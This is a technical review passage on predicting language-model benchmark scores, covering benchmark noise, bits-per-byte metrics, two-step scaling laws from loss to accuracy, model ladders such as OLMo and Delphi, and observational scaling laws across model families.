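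The researchers compared this ratio with how often small models ranked the 25 collections of text in the same order as the 1-billion-parameter models did. Signal alone and noise alone had little relation to this agreement, but the ratio had an $R^2$ of 0.626. Their appendix gives 0.569 for what appears to be the same comparison. They chose their definition of signal from over 20 candidates because it gave the highest correlation, which would tend to inflate the $R^2$. The choice made little difference here, since using the standard deviation between models instead of the largest gap gives 0.566.

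When forecasting a score, the noise that matters is the large model's. The researchers fitted scaling laws to a ladder of models with 190 million to 3.2 billion parameters and predicted the scores of OLMo 2 13B, which used about 30 times the compute of the largest model in the ladder. Benchmarks on which the 13-billion-parameter model was noisier tended to have larger forecast errors, with an $R^2$ of 0.426. They suggest that this noise sets a lower limit on the error. If the last checkpoints differ by 2 points, a forecast within half a point of the final one was partly lucky. Noise leaves more than half of the variation in error unexplained, which is unsurprising because even a score without noise can depart from the fitted scaling law.

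A benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio also changes with the size of the models. SocialIQA's ratio fell from 8.7 among models with about the compute of OLMo 2 1B to 1.9 at the level of OLMo 2 32B, because strong models all get similar scores. The ratio for a 500-problem version of the MATH competition problems rose from 0.9 at the 1B level to 4.5 at the 7B level. At these larger scales, the signal comes from different companies' models, so it reflects differences in architecture and method as well as in training data.

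### Averaging checkpoints and dropping subtasks

Averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints is the way to reduce noise that takes the least extra compute. Heineman and colleagues did this for models of 60 million and 1 billion parameters, scored by bits per byte. For the average over all 30 benchmarks, the share of pairs of collections that the small models ranked correctly rose from 68.9% to 71.3%. The gains were smaller on single benchmarks, and several scores fell slightly. The 25 collections make 300 pairs, so a change of one percentage point is only three pairs. With the benchmarks' usual scores, such as accuracy, the gain on the 30-benchmark average was much larger, from 62% to 77%.

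Averaging the checkpoints of the ladder models also reduced the error of scaling laws on 20 of the 30 benchmarks. The error fell from 7.5 points to 3.9 on GSM8K and from 4.1 to 2.5 on BoolQ. It rose from 7.7 to 8.9 on HumanEval and from 27 to 84 on one variant of GSM8K. An error that large means the fitted curve failed, which averaging can't fix.

Dropping the noisiest parts of a benchmark can help too. The researchers ranked MMLU's 57 subjects by signal-to-noise ratio and kept the best 16, which raised the share of correctly ranked pairs by 2.6 points. Keeping six subtasks of the AutoBencher test raised that share by 5 points. A developer would have to choose the number of subtasks without knowing which number works best, so might gain less.

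They suspected that a low ratio can also be a sign of faulty questions. An earlier audit had found errors in at least 5% of the questions in each of 20 MMLU subjects, and 10 of those subjects were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is weak support, because we would expect about seven by chance.

### Bits per byte in place of accuracy

The largest improvement came when Heineman and colleagues replaced each benchmark's usual score with the bits per byte of the correct answer. Each pair in the table gives the result for the usual score first, then for bits per byte. The forecast error is relative to the true value, and the last column is for ranking 1-billion-parameter models using 150-million-parameter ones.

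| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio | Forecast error for the 13B model | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 9.8 → 35.9 | 4.3% → 0.4% | 89% → 92% |
| ARC Challenge | 6.6 → 44.8 | 9.7% → 2.1% | 83% → 95% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 → 14.9 | 1.4% → 1.0% | 74% → 95% |
| SQuAD (reading) | 23.8 → 29.0 | 7.6% → 27.8% | 60% → 62% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 → 7.0 | 38.6% → 5.9% | 46% → 77% |
| MBPP | 2.0 → 41.8 | 23.6% → 1.0% | 68% → 95% |

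Bits per byte ranked pairs better on 90% of the benchmarks and had a lower forecast error on 73%. SQuAD is a clear exception, where bits per byte had a higher ratio but nearly four times the error.

These gains may not carry over to accuracy. Heineman and colleagues use the same metric for the small and large models, so the table shows only that small models' bits per byte predict large models' bits per byte. Magnusson and colleagues tested whether a closely related metric, the probability small models give the correct answer, predicts large models' accuracy. On the two mathematics tests, that probability did not help predict which large model would be more accurate, but it ranked over 80% of pairs correctly when they judged the large models by the same probability.

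In a study from October 2026, Min trained models of three sizes repeatedly on the same text and plotted eight benchmarks against batch size, the amount of text the model processes between adjustments to its parameters. Validation loss followed a clean U-shape, with its minimum at an intermediate batch size. Bits per byte followed the same kind of curve in most cases, while accuracy was more erratic. Min judged smoothness from the shape of the curves and gives no numerical measure of it.

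The two metrics disagree in another comparison from the same study, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in three ways for 5,722 steps. The model with the best bits per byte on HellaSwag (0.898) had the worst accuracy, 40.7%, while the most accurate, at 45.8%, had a slightly worse 0.903 bits per byte. A developer who chose by bits per byte, the smoother metric, would have lost five points of accuracy. These are single runs, but the results are consistent with wrong answers gaining probability along with the right one.

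### The format of the answers

The format of a multiple-choice question can determine whether small models score above chance. The evaluator can compare the probabilities the model gives to the full answers, or list the answers with letters and ask for a letter. Heineman and colleagues used both formats because their models of up to 1 billion parameters scored at chance when they had to pick a letter. If a forecaster tests a ladder of such small models with the letter format, their scores form a flat line. Switching formats between the ladder and the large model adds a jump in scores that is unrelated to compute.

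Adding questions can't average out the effect of format, because the whole test uses the same format. The effect can be large, as when adding a solved example changed the PaLM models' scores on Redefine. Heineman and colleagues name the test configuration as a further source of noise but don't measure it.

### Matching the questions to the model

A question that a model is certain to get right, or certain to get wrong, adds almost nothing to a measurement of its ability. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) therefore give different models different questions. They use item response theory, which Truong and colleagues later linked to compute, and fit the same kind of S-shaped curve to each question. They used the public results of 102 models on six benchmarks to estimate each question's difficulty and its discrimination $d_j$, the steepness of its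 curve. To test a new model, they hold these values fixed and find the ability that best explains its right and wrong answers.

The test proceeds one question at a time. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the unused question with the highest Fisher information, a measure of how much the answer will narrow the estimate:

$$I = d_j^2\, p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$$

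where $p_{ij}$ is the predicted chance that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly. The information is highest when that chance is even. For a question with $d_j = 2$, it is 1 if its difficulty equals the model's ability, and 0.07 if the two differ by 2. A weak model thus gets easy questions and a strong one hard questions. The program also avoids questions with low discrimination, many of which have wrong labels. In tests of 100 MMLU questions, random selection included 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, and this method 0.01.

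Hofmann and colleagues tried it on 61 to 94 checkpoints from each of six training runs, with models of 2.8 to 65 billion parameters. They used two measures, and lower is better for both. The first is the total up-and-down movement of the score during training divided by its overall change, which is close to 1 for a steadily rising curve. For the second, they used the result on one benchmark to predict a model's rank on another test of the same skill, and counted how many places the prediction was off.

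| | 10 questions | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Movement during training** | | | | |
| Random questions, accuracy | 29.0 | 19.1 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| Random questions, ability | 18.2 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
| Chosen questions, ability | 10.7 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| **Error in rank on another test** | | | | |
| Random questions, accuracy | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| Random questions, ability | 14.1 | 11.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
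| Chosen questions, ability | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.3 |

Most of the improvement in ranking comes from estimating ability instead of accuracy, and most of the reduction in noise comes from choosing the questions. The curve was steadier with 50 chosen questions than with 500 random ones. The method also detected progress that accuracy missed. During the last 30% of OLMo 2 7B's training, estimated ability kept improving while accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag questions showed no clear rise.

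The experiments follow models through training and don't extrapolate from small models to a large one. The method is also at its weakest in forecasting. If none of the 102 models could answer a question, its difficulty can't be estimated from the data, so all such questions get the same maximum difficulty. A model stronger than all of them will soon be given those questions, and the estimates can't distinguish the harder ones from the rest. Hofmann and colleagues recommend refitting the difficulties regularly with newer models, but a forecaster has to predict a model's score before that model exists.

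## Forecasting a score in two steps, through loss

Loss follows compute more closely than accuracy does, and it varies less between training runs. Many forecasters therefore extrapolate a curve of loss against compute to the planned model, then use a second curve to convert the predicted loss into a score. This method has predicted accuracy to within two points on some benchmarks for a model with 200 times the compute of any used to fit the curves, but on others it has missed by more than 10% of the true score.

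### Two curves and a chain

The loss fit gives a model's loss from the size of the network and the amount of training text. It is usually the Chinchilla formula or, for models that all divide their compute in the same way, a power law in compute plus an irreducible constant. The accuracy fit then gives the score from the loss. Most forecasters use a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{Acc}(L) = b + \frac{a}{1+e^{k(L-L_0)}}$$

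Here $b$ is the floor, $a$ is the distance from the floor to the highest possible score, $L_0$ is the loss at which the score is halfway up, and $k$ is the steepness. A weak model has a loss far above $L_0$, so the exponential is very large and the score stays near $b$. As the loss falls past $L_0$, the score climbs and then levels off near $a+b$. To forecast a score, one puts the planned model's size and amount of training data into the loss fit, then puts the resulting loss into the accuracy fit.

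The invented numbers below come from a loss fit of $0.5 + 0.5\,(C/10^{19})^{-0.1}$ and an accuracy fit for a four-option test, with $b = 0.25$, $a = 0.75$, $k = 10$ and $L_0 = 0.75$.

| Compute (FLOP) | $10^{19}$ | $10^{20}$ | $10^{21}$ | $10^{23}$ (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.000 | 0.897 | 0.815 | 0.699 |
| Accuracy | 31% | 39% | 51% | 72% |

A forecaster with only the three smaller models has to extrapolate compute by a factor of 100, but the fit from loss to accuracy only has to extend from a loss of 0.815 to 0.699. That fit can also use checkpoints saved partway through training, since each has both a loss and a score. A few training runs can supply hundreds of data points.

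The loss that links the two curves can be the general validation loss on a broad corpus such as C4, or the loss on the benchmark's correct answers, usually in bits per byte. General loss is very smooth because it averages over a lot of text, but most of that text is unrelated to the benchmark. The answer loss is more closely related to the score but noisier, because a benchmark's answers contain little text. Neither loss accounts for the wrong choices, so the accuracy fit works only if their effect changes regularly as the loss falls.

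### Average error over many tasks

Gadre and colleagues used general loss in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. They trained 104 models of 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of text, and measured their loss on C4. They then related this loss to the average error over 17 tasks, where error is the share of questions a model gets wrong:

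$$\text{Err}(L) = \epsilon - c\,e^{-\gamma L}$$

The constants $\epsilon$, $c$ and $\gamma$ come from the fit. As the loss falls, the exponential term grows, so the error falls faster and faster. A sigmoid does roughly the same near its floor, because when $L$ is well above $L_0$, the 1 in its denominator is negligible and accuracy is close to $b + a\,e^{-k(L-L_0)}$, which is the same formula with different symbols. The law therefore suits models still in the lower part of the S, but it doesn't level off near a perfect score as a sigmoid does.

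Their loss fit handles models with different amounts of text per parameter. With $M$ for the tokens-per-parameter ratio, it is

$$L(C,M) = E + \left(uM^{\eta} + vM^{-\eta}\right)C^{-\eta}$$

where $u$, $v$ and $\eta$ are fitted constants. This is the Chinchilla formula with the two exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set equal, and $\eta$ is half their common value. Changing $M$ multiplies the reducible loss by a constant but doesn't change how fast it falls with compute. On a plot with logarithmic axes, models with different ratios therefore lie on parallel lines.

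Five small models, trained with a total of $2.4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, were enough to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, which took about 300 times as much compute. Only one of the five was trained at a ratio other than 20 tokens per parameter, so the estimate of how this ratio affects loss depended heavily on that model.

The accuracy fit needed more compute than the loss fit. Gadre and colleagues added a 1.4-billion-parameter model, which raised the total to $2.7 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, about eleven times what the loss fit had used. They then predicted the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model to within 1 percentage point. That model was trained with about 24 times the compute of the largest model in the fit.

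The choice of tasks made this forecast easier. Gadre and colleagues started from the 46 tasks that Lourie and colleagues later reclassified, and kept the 17 on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points above chance. This excluded the tasks on which small models still scored near chance. Averaging also lets errors in opposite directions on different tasks cancel out, and Gadre and colleagues say that individual tasks can be difficult to predict.

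### Individual tasks from a model ladder

An average over 17 tasks is little help to a developer who wants to know a model's MMLU score. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) set out to predict scores on individual benchmarks without first searching for the best settings at each model size. Gadre and colleagues had tried 435 configurations of small models before choosing four.

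The ladder has four model sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The researchers trained each size on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter, making 16 models with the same architecture and data as the targets. Varying this ratio avoids the problem *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage* describes, in which a ladder with a single ratio can't separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of data.

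The two targets were OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, trained on about 4 and 5 trillion tokens. They used about 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest ladder model. The whole ladder took $5.2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, less than 1% of the targets' combined compute. The forecast also had to extrapolate in tokens per parameter, because the targets had roughly 570 and 380, above the ladder's maximum of 200.

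To predict loss, Bhagia and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula separately for each benchmark, using the bits per byte of its correct answers. They averaged the last five checkpoints of each run to reduce noise. To predict accuracy from loss, they used about 1,400 checkpoints from all stages of training except the first 10%, which were too erratic. They also added an artificial point at zero loss and 100% accuracy, because on some tasks the ladder models were too weak to show where the top of the curve should be.

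The forecasts for both targets were within 2 points of the true accuracy on MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and SocialIQA. Over all eight benchmarks, the average error was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. In the same study, fitting accuracy to model size and data in one step gave average errors above 30 points.

The table gives errors relative to the true value for the 13-billion-parameter model on six of the benchmarks. OpenBookQA is a set of elementary science questions.

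| Benchmark | Answer loss | Accuracy, predicted from answer loss | Accuracy, predicted from C4 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.2% | 0.7% | 5.0% |
| HellaSwag | 1.2% | 2.5% | 5.7% |
| PIQA | 2.7% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| SocialIQA | 3.6% | 2.7% | 7.6% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.9% | 7.8% | 10.4% |
| ARC Easy | 16.0% | 11.4% | 1.9% |

The forecasts for OpenBookQA and ARC Easy went wrong at different steps. On OpenBookQA, the loss forecast was almost exact, so the error must come from the accuracy fit. On ARC Easy, the ladder predicted a much too high loss, which made the predicted accuracy too low. ARC Challenge had the same problem, with an accuracy error of 17.5%.

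Forecasts using general loss were much more accurate than those using answer loss on ARC Easy, but less accurate on MMLU and HellaSwag. Bhagia and colleagues suggest that general loss works well where C4 contains text similar to the benchmark. If so, a forecaster would need to know about the overlap in advance. A good result on one model also may not carry over to another. On OpenBookQA, the error using C4 loss was 2.0% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 10.4% for the larger one.

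They also tried an intermediate loss that takes the wrong answers into account. On MMLU, it gave errors of 18% and 20% for the two targets, compared with about 1% for the plain answer loss, even though it should in principle be the best guide to accuracy. This fits Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that most of the link to compute disappears when the calculation includes the wrong answers. On OpenBookQA and SocialIQA, however, this loss forecast the 13-billion-parameter model better than the plain answer loss did.

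A closer fit to the ladder models does not guarantee a better forecast for the targets. When the researchers predicted loss from compute alone, instead of from model size and data, the curve fit the ladder models less closely on every task. Yet its average error in the targets' loss was slightly lower, at about 4.4% instead of 5.2% for the smaller model and 5.9% instead of 6.6% for the larger. Most of the gain came from the two ARC tests, and compute alone ignores the tokens-per-parameter ratio, so there is little reason to expect the same advantage on other targets.

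### Borrowing stronger models for the accuracy fit

If every model in the ladder scores at the floor, the accuracy fit cannot estimate $L_0$ or $k$. Forecasters can add stronger existing models to this fit, even ones from another project. The loss fit still uses only the ladder.

Meta used this two-step method for Llama 3, as described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It first trained small models with $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $10^{22}$ FLOP on its chosen mixture of text, and used them to relate compute to the loss on a benchmark's correct answers. It then related that loss to accuracy, adding older models trained with more compute. The flagship model used about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, nearly 4,000 times as much as the largest of these small models, which Meta describes as an extrapolation of four orders of magnitude.

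Meta says the forecast was quite accurate and only slightly underestimated the flagship's performance. But the published forecast covers only ARC Challenge, where a model as strong as the flagship answers nearly every question correctly. A sigmoid is almost flat near its top, so even a sizeable error in the predicted loss would barely have changed the predicted score. The result is therefore better evidence that the method can predict when a benchmark is about to saturate than that it can predict a score in the middle of the range.

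The most ambitious public test is Delphi, a series of models published in 2026 by Will Held and other researchers at Marin, an open research project at Open Athena. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes 81 small runs at seven compute budgets, from about $3 \times 10^{18}$ to $4 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, and seven larger runs held out to test the forecasts. At each budget, the researchers varied the balance between model size and the amount of training data. One run, documented in Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, trained a model with 6.7 billion parameters on only about one token per parameter.

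The largest held-out run used $10^{23}$ FLOP to train 25 billion parameters on about 630 billion tokens. The team registered its forecast in advance, and Marin's *About Delphi* reports that the final loss was within 0.2% of it. According to the model card, the forecast took 300 times less compute than the run, but that figure counts only the largest single run in the fit. If the 81 runs in the fit were spread evenly over the seven budgets, about a dozen used the largest budget, and those alone would total more than 3% of the final run's compute.

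One run can't show how accurate the forecasts usually are. *Meta Models* (2026) calculates that the team's forecasts missed the loss by an average of 0.0182 nats across all seven held-out runs. The 0.2% error on the largest run would be 0.005 nats at a loss of 2.5 nats, so that forecast was more accurate than the team's average if both figures refer to the same loss. On average, the team's forecasts were still far more accurate than those of a Chinchilla formula fitted to the same 81 runs, which missed by 0.149 nats.

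Held's team also forecast scores on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K. For the loss fit, they used the log probability of the choices on multiple-choice tests and bits per byte on tests with generated answers. Marin notes that below about $10^{21}$ FLOP, accuracy stays near chance even while these measures improve. All 81 runs in the loss fit were below that level and could contribute almost nothing to the accuracy fit, so the team fitted the sigmoid to a pool of outside models instead.

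The model card gives an error for the loss forecast but not for the three benchmarks. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) tests the same procedure on Delphi. It uses outside models to fit the sigmoid, then holds back the larger Delphi models and fits the curve from compute to bits per byte on the rest. The sigmoid fits well, but holding back enough of the larger models makes the forecast of bits per byte inaccurate, which leads to poor score predictions.

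The 0.2% is therefore weak evidence of how well the method predicts a benchmark. Marin measured that loss on general text, whereas the benchmark forecasts depend on the loss on a benchmark's answers, which is harder to extrapolate. Outside models solve the problem of finding the sigmoid, but they can't help with the loss fit. *Hinted Scaling Laws* proposes another way to get a signal from models that are still at the floor.

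Open Athena has since made further forecasts of loss. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that a Marin model with 129 billion parameters, of which it uses 16 billion for each token, finished within 1% of its registered forecast. *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (Open Athena, 2026) announced a published forecast of a much larger model's loss on Paloma, a standard collection of texts for comparing losses. That model uses 23 billion parameters per token and finished pretraining on 5 November, after 18 trillion tokens, according to *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026). By the usual estimate, this took about $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, 25 times as much as the largest Delphi model.

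### When equal loss means equal ability

The accuracy fit assumes that two models with the same loss get the same score, even if one is small and trained for a long time and the other is large and trained briefly. Du and colleagues found that this held for models of different sizes on twelve datasets, but they trained all of them on the same text, and the assumption is less safe when the training text differs.

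Researchers have studied this by comparing losses with other losses. Suppose a model's loss on text $x$ and its loss on text $y$ both follow power laws in compute, each with its own irreducible part $E_x$ or $E_y$. Solving one law for compute and substituting it into the other gives

$$L_y = K\,(L_x - E_x)^{\kappa} + E_y$$

where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the two exponents. With $\kappa = 1$, halving the reducible loss on one text halves it on the other. With $\kappa = 0.5$, it reduces the other by only 29%. The formula is called a shifted power law because the irreducible losses shift the curve along both axes.

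*Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) uses such laws to take a scaling law already fitted on one dataset and predict the results of training on another. In one experiment, the researchers had only eight training runs on ProofPile 2, a collection of mathematical and scientific writing. They found that linking the losses from these runs to losses on the first dataset can give better predictions than fitting a law to the eight runs alone, because it also uses what was learned from the first dataset.

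*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan and colleagues, 2025) investigated why models follow different loss-to-loss curves. The researchers varied the pretraining data, tokenizer, training settings and architecture, including Mamba, which processes text quite differently from a transformer. Shifted power laws fitted well throughout, and the pretraining data determined which curve a model followed. Two models trained on the same data and with the same loss on general text therefore have about the same loss on a benchmark, even if their designs differ.

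This supports the part of the assumption about loss better than the part about accuracy. The study used test loss as a stand-in for performance, and the law held on ARC Challenge even for a model that never scored above chance. Two models with equal loss on the correct answers can still differ in accuracy, because they may give different probabilities to the wrong answers.

In their 2026 paper on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues call the assumption the perplexity-capability correspondence (perplexity is $e^L$, where $L$ is the loss), citing Mayilvahanan and colleagues. They use it to decide which of two architectures is better, not to predict a score. For this, it is enough that the model with the lower loss is also more capable, even if nobody can predict its abilities.

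The correspondence can fail when models are trained on different text, as it did on CoQA for the models pretrained on C4 and RedPajama. A forecaster who changes the data mixture between the ladder and the large run therefore needs a new accuracy fit, at least when using general loss.

Repeating text is a milder change, and it is becoming more common as developers run short of new text. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models of 14 to 600 million parameters on text that they repeated or had another model paraphrase. They report that improvements in validation loss carried over to benchmark scores across these settings. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that models with equal loss get equal scores, and the models were small.

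Repetition affects the loss fit. Qin and colleagues replace $D$ in the Chinchilla formula with $D + \eta D'$, where $D'$ is the number of repeated or paraphrased tokens and $\eta$ is the value of each one relative to a fresh token. The benefit of repetition has an upper limit. By their constants, the limit for a 600-million-parameter model with 20 fresh tokens per parameter is equivalent to adding about four times the original amount of fresh text. For a model with 7 billion parameters, far outside the range they tested, it would be about one and a half times. A forecast based on small models trained only on fresh text would therefore be too optimistic about a large model that has to repeat text.

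It is surprising, then, that outside models work so well. Meta's older models and Delphi's outside pool learned from different text than the models being forecast, so they could easily have followed a different curve. The choice of loss probably helps, because both teams used the probabilities of the benchmark's own answers, which reflect how much a model has learned about the test's subject, whatever text it learned from. The good fit in *Hinted Scaling Laws* is consistent with this. A model that had seen the test questions during training might still not follow the same curve.

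Even when models are trained on identical data, their loss may not correspond to their benchmark scores. Zhao and colleagues retrained copies of Qwen2.5 on one data mixture, and the training loss did not show which had failed on MMLU.

### How a small error in loss grows

The slope of the sigmoid determines how much an error in the predicted loss costs. If $s$ is the fraction of the way from the floor to the top, the size of the slope is

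$$\left|\frac{d\,\text{Acc}}{dL}\right| = a\,k\,s(1-s)$$

The slope is greatest halfway up the curve, where $s = 0.5$ and the slope is $ak/4$. If the score runs from 0% to 100% and the steepness is 10 per unit of loss, the maximum slope is 2.5, so a loss error of 0.02 shifts the forecast by up to 5 points. On a four-option test, where the usable range is only 75 points, the same error shifts it by up to 3.75 points. In the invented example above, an error of that size in either direction would put the forecast of 72% anywhere from 68% to 75%.

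The same error in loss changes the predicted score less near either end of the curve. If the true loss is 0.2 above $L_0$, an error of 0.02 changes the predicted score by about 2 points, and at 0.4 above it, by less than half a point. But larger errors have lopsided effects there. Suppose the predicted loss is 0.2 above $L_0$, which gives a predicted score of 12% on a test with a floor of zero. The actual score will be 5% if the loss turns out 0.1 higher than predicted, and 27% if it turns out 0.1 lower. When a model's score is just starting to rise above the floor, the forecast range should therefore extend further above the predicted score than below it.

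Errors as small as those in Marin's loss forecasts can shift a predicted benchmark score by several points, even though forecasters would call the loss predictions good. If a benchmark had a steepness of 10 per nat, Delphi's average error of 0.0182 nats would shift the predicted score by up to 4.5 points. An error of 1% in a loss of 2.5 nats, which is within the accuracy Hall reports for the 129-billion-parameter model, would shift it by about 6 points.

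Loss errors also tend to grow with the extrapolation factor. In *Meta Models*, researchers tried to improve on the Delphi forecasts by using TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from tables of data, to predict and correct the errors of the Chinchilla formula. The average error was about 0.005 nats at $10^{21}$ FLOP and 0.006 at $10^{22}$, but 0.032 at $10^{23}$. With the same steepness, an error of 0.032 nats could throw the score forecast off by 8 points. The researchers made these predictions after the runs had finished, and there was only one run at the largest size.

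Error bars don't necessarily reveal the problem. In *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi simulated scaling data like those of the Pythia models and found that standard confidence intervals for loss were too narrow beyond the range of the data. Such intervals assume that the formula is correct, which the forecaster can't check beyond that range. If the forecaster converts a loss interval that is too narrow into an accuracy interval, that interval will be too narrow as well.

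The accuracy fit also adds error. Setting $L_0$ 0.02 too high has the same effect on the forecast as predicting a loss 0.02 too low. Hu and colleagues also argue that logistic curves are too rigid. If the errors from the two fits are independent, their squares add, so typical errors of 5 points from the loss fit and 3 points from the accuracy fit would combine to about 6 points.

Bhagia and colleagues looked for a way to tell in advance which benchmarks would be hard to forecast. For each of ten benchmarks, they measured how much the answer loss of their largest ladder model varied over its last ten checkpoints, and compared this with the error in the accuracy forecast for the 7-billion-parameter target. The correlation was 0.82, so noisier benchmarks tended to have larger forecast errors. Heineman and colleagues later found a similar pattern with a larger ladder.

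The errors of the two fits can also cancel. On BoolQ, the loss forecast for the 7-billion-parameter model was off by 11.4%, and the accuracy fit was off by 4.3% when given the true loss, yet the chained forecast was off by only 1.8%. On Winogrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to, the accuracy fit was off by 23.7% and the chained forecast by 8.9%. Bhagia and colleagues left both benchmarks out of their main eight because they were noisy. The BoolQ forecast would still look like one of the better ones if judged only by its final error, so a backtest of a two-step method should report the error of each fit separately.

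## Forecasting across model families and after post-training

A developer with its own model ladder can keep the training recipe fixed while compute grows. Most other forecasters rely on published scores for models from many developers, and most of those models had further training after pretraining. A single curve of score against compute fits data this mixed badly.

### Why one curve in compute fails

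Model families gain very different amounts of ability from the same compute. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) combined scores on eight common benchmarks into a measure of general ability, then fitted a straight line for each family relating this measure to the logarithm of compute. The table shows five of these lines. The ability scale has no natural unit, so only differences between values matter.

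| Family | Rise in ability per tenfold compute | Ability at $10^{23}$ FLOP, from the line |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Falcon | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| BLOOM | 0.17 | −0.13 |
| OPT | 0.13 | −0.15 |

Based on these lines, no single factor converts compute between OPT and Llama 2, even though Meta trained both families. An OPT model needs about $10^{23}$ FLOP to match a Llama 2 model trained with $3 \times 10^{22}$, or about three times the compute. To match a Llama 2 model trained with $10^{23}$ FLOP, it would need about $1.2 \times 10^{25}$, or 120 times the compute, if OPT's line continued that far.

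Training methods also improve from year to year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates the increase in compute that would give the same improvement. If ability rises by $k$ for each unit of $\ln C$, and better methods add $\Delta b$ a year at fixed compute, then a year of progress is equivalent to multiplying compute by $e^{\Delta b/k}$. The Llama 2 family gives $k = 0.20$ and $\Delta b = 0.26$, so the factor is about 4, and the first LLaMA family gives about 5. The 95% intervals are 1 to 10 and 2 to 10 respectively, so over two years the factor could be anywhere from about 1, meaning almost no gain, to 100. The calculation also assumes that $k$ is the same at every scale.

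Post-training raises scores without adding to pretraining compute. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1 from the same pretrained model as DeepSeek-V3, mainly by adding reinforcement learning, so R1 would sit directly above V3 on a plot of ability against pretraining compute. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score per model. It gives V3 a score of 133.1 and R1 139.7, and their 90% intervals don't overlap.

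How much post-training raises scores depends on the test. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* finds that on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, models without post-training score close to the best post-trained models with similar compute, but far below them on competition mathematics and instruction following.

Benchmark scores also vary with inference compute, the arithmetic a model does while answering. A model can reason at length before answering, and the software around it, called a scaffold, can let it run programs and try again. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a simple scaffold solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The best public scaffold known to use the same model solved 62.2%, and training compute can't explain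 any of that 29-point difference.

### Ability from a table of scores

Ruan and colleagues accounted for differences between families by putting ability instead of compute on the horizontal axis. They collected the scores of 77 pretrained models from 21 families on the eight benchmarks and applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models, then further sums uncorrelated with it. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three for about 97%.

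The first component gives every benchmark a positive weight, from 0.55 for GSM8K and 0.45 for MMLU down to 0.08 for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The researchers interpret this component as general ability. The second contrasts mathematics and programming with tests such as HellaSwag, and the third mostly reflects HumanEval.

These percentages are high partly because the models vary so much in strength. In a table with both very weak and very strong models, almost any two benchmarks that improve with scale will be correlated. Models of similar overall strength can still differ a good deal on a particular task.

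For model $m$ in family $f$, with abilities $S_m$ and training compute $C_m$, the observational scaling law is

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f, \qquad \text{score}_m \approx \sigma(\beta \cdot S_m + \alpha)$$

where $\sigma$ is a sigmoid. The constants $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ belong to the family, and $\beta$ and $\alpha$ belong to the task. Families can thus differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, but two models with the same abilities should get the same score on a new task. Ability plays the part that loss plays in a two-step forecast, with the advantage that benchmark scores are comparable between models with different training text and tokenizers.

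The lines for general ability fit well, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.94 in each of the twelve plotted families. However, many families have only three to five models, and a straight line easily fits so few points. The later work on prescriptive scaling repeated the analysis with post-trained models. The first three components again explained about 95% of the variation, but only the first rose clearly with compute.

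*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) uses one statistical model to estimate family-specific abilities and their effect on each benchmark. It treats model size and the amount of training data as separate inputs, so two models with equal compute can have different predicted abilities. It also finds that a few skills can explain performance on many benchmarks, but identifies them as mathematics, instruction following, common sense, and logical and linguistic reasoning. The evidence that there are only a few underlying skills therefore seems stronger than the evidence for what they are.

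### Backtests on emergent and agentic tasks

Ruan and colleagues tested the method by fitting it to the 47 models with no more compute than Llama 2 7B ($8.4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP) and predicting the scores of the other 30. They used four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei, Tay and colleagues had labelled emergent. Many of the 47 models were already close to perfect on the two arithmetic tasks, so for those tasks they cut the compute limit by three quarters and removed GSM8K from the ability measure. The table gives the typical error on the stronger models, in percentage points, calculated from the published mean squared errors.

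| Task | One curve in compute | Curve in ability |
|---|---|---|
| Word unscrambling | 11 | 6 |
| Questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

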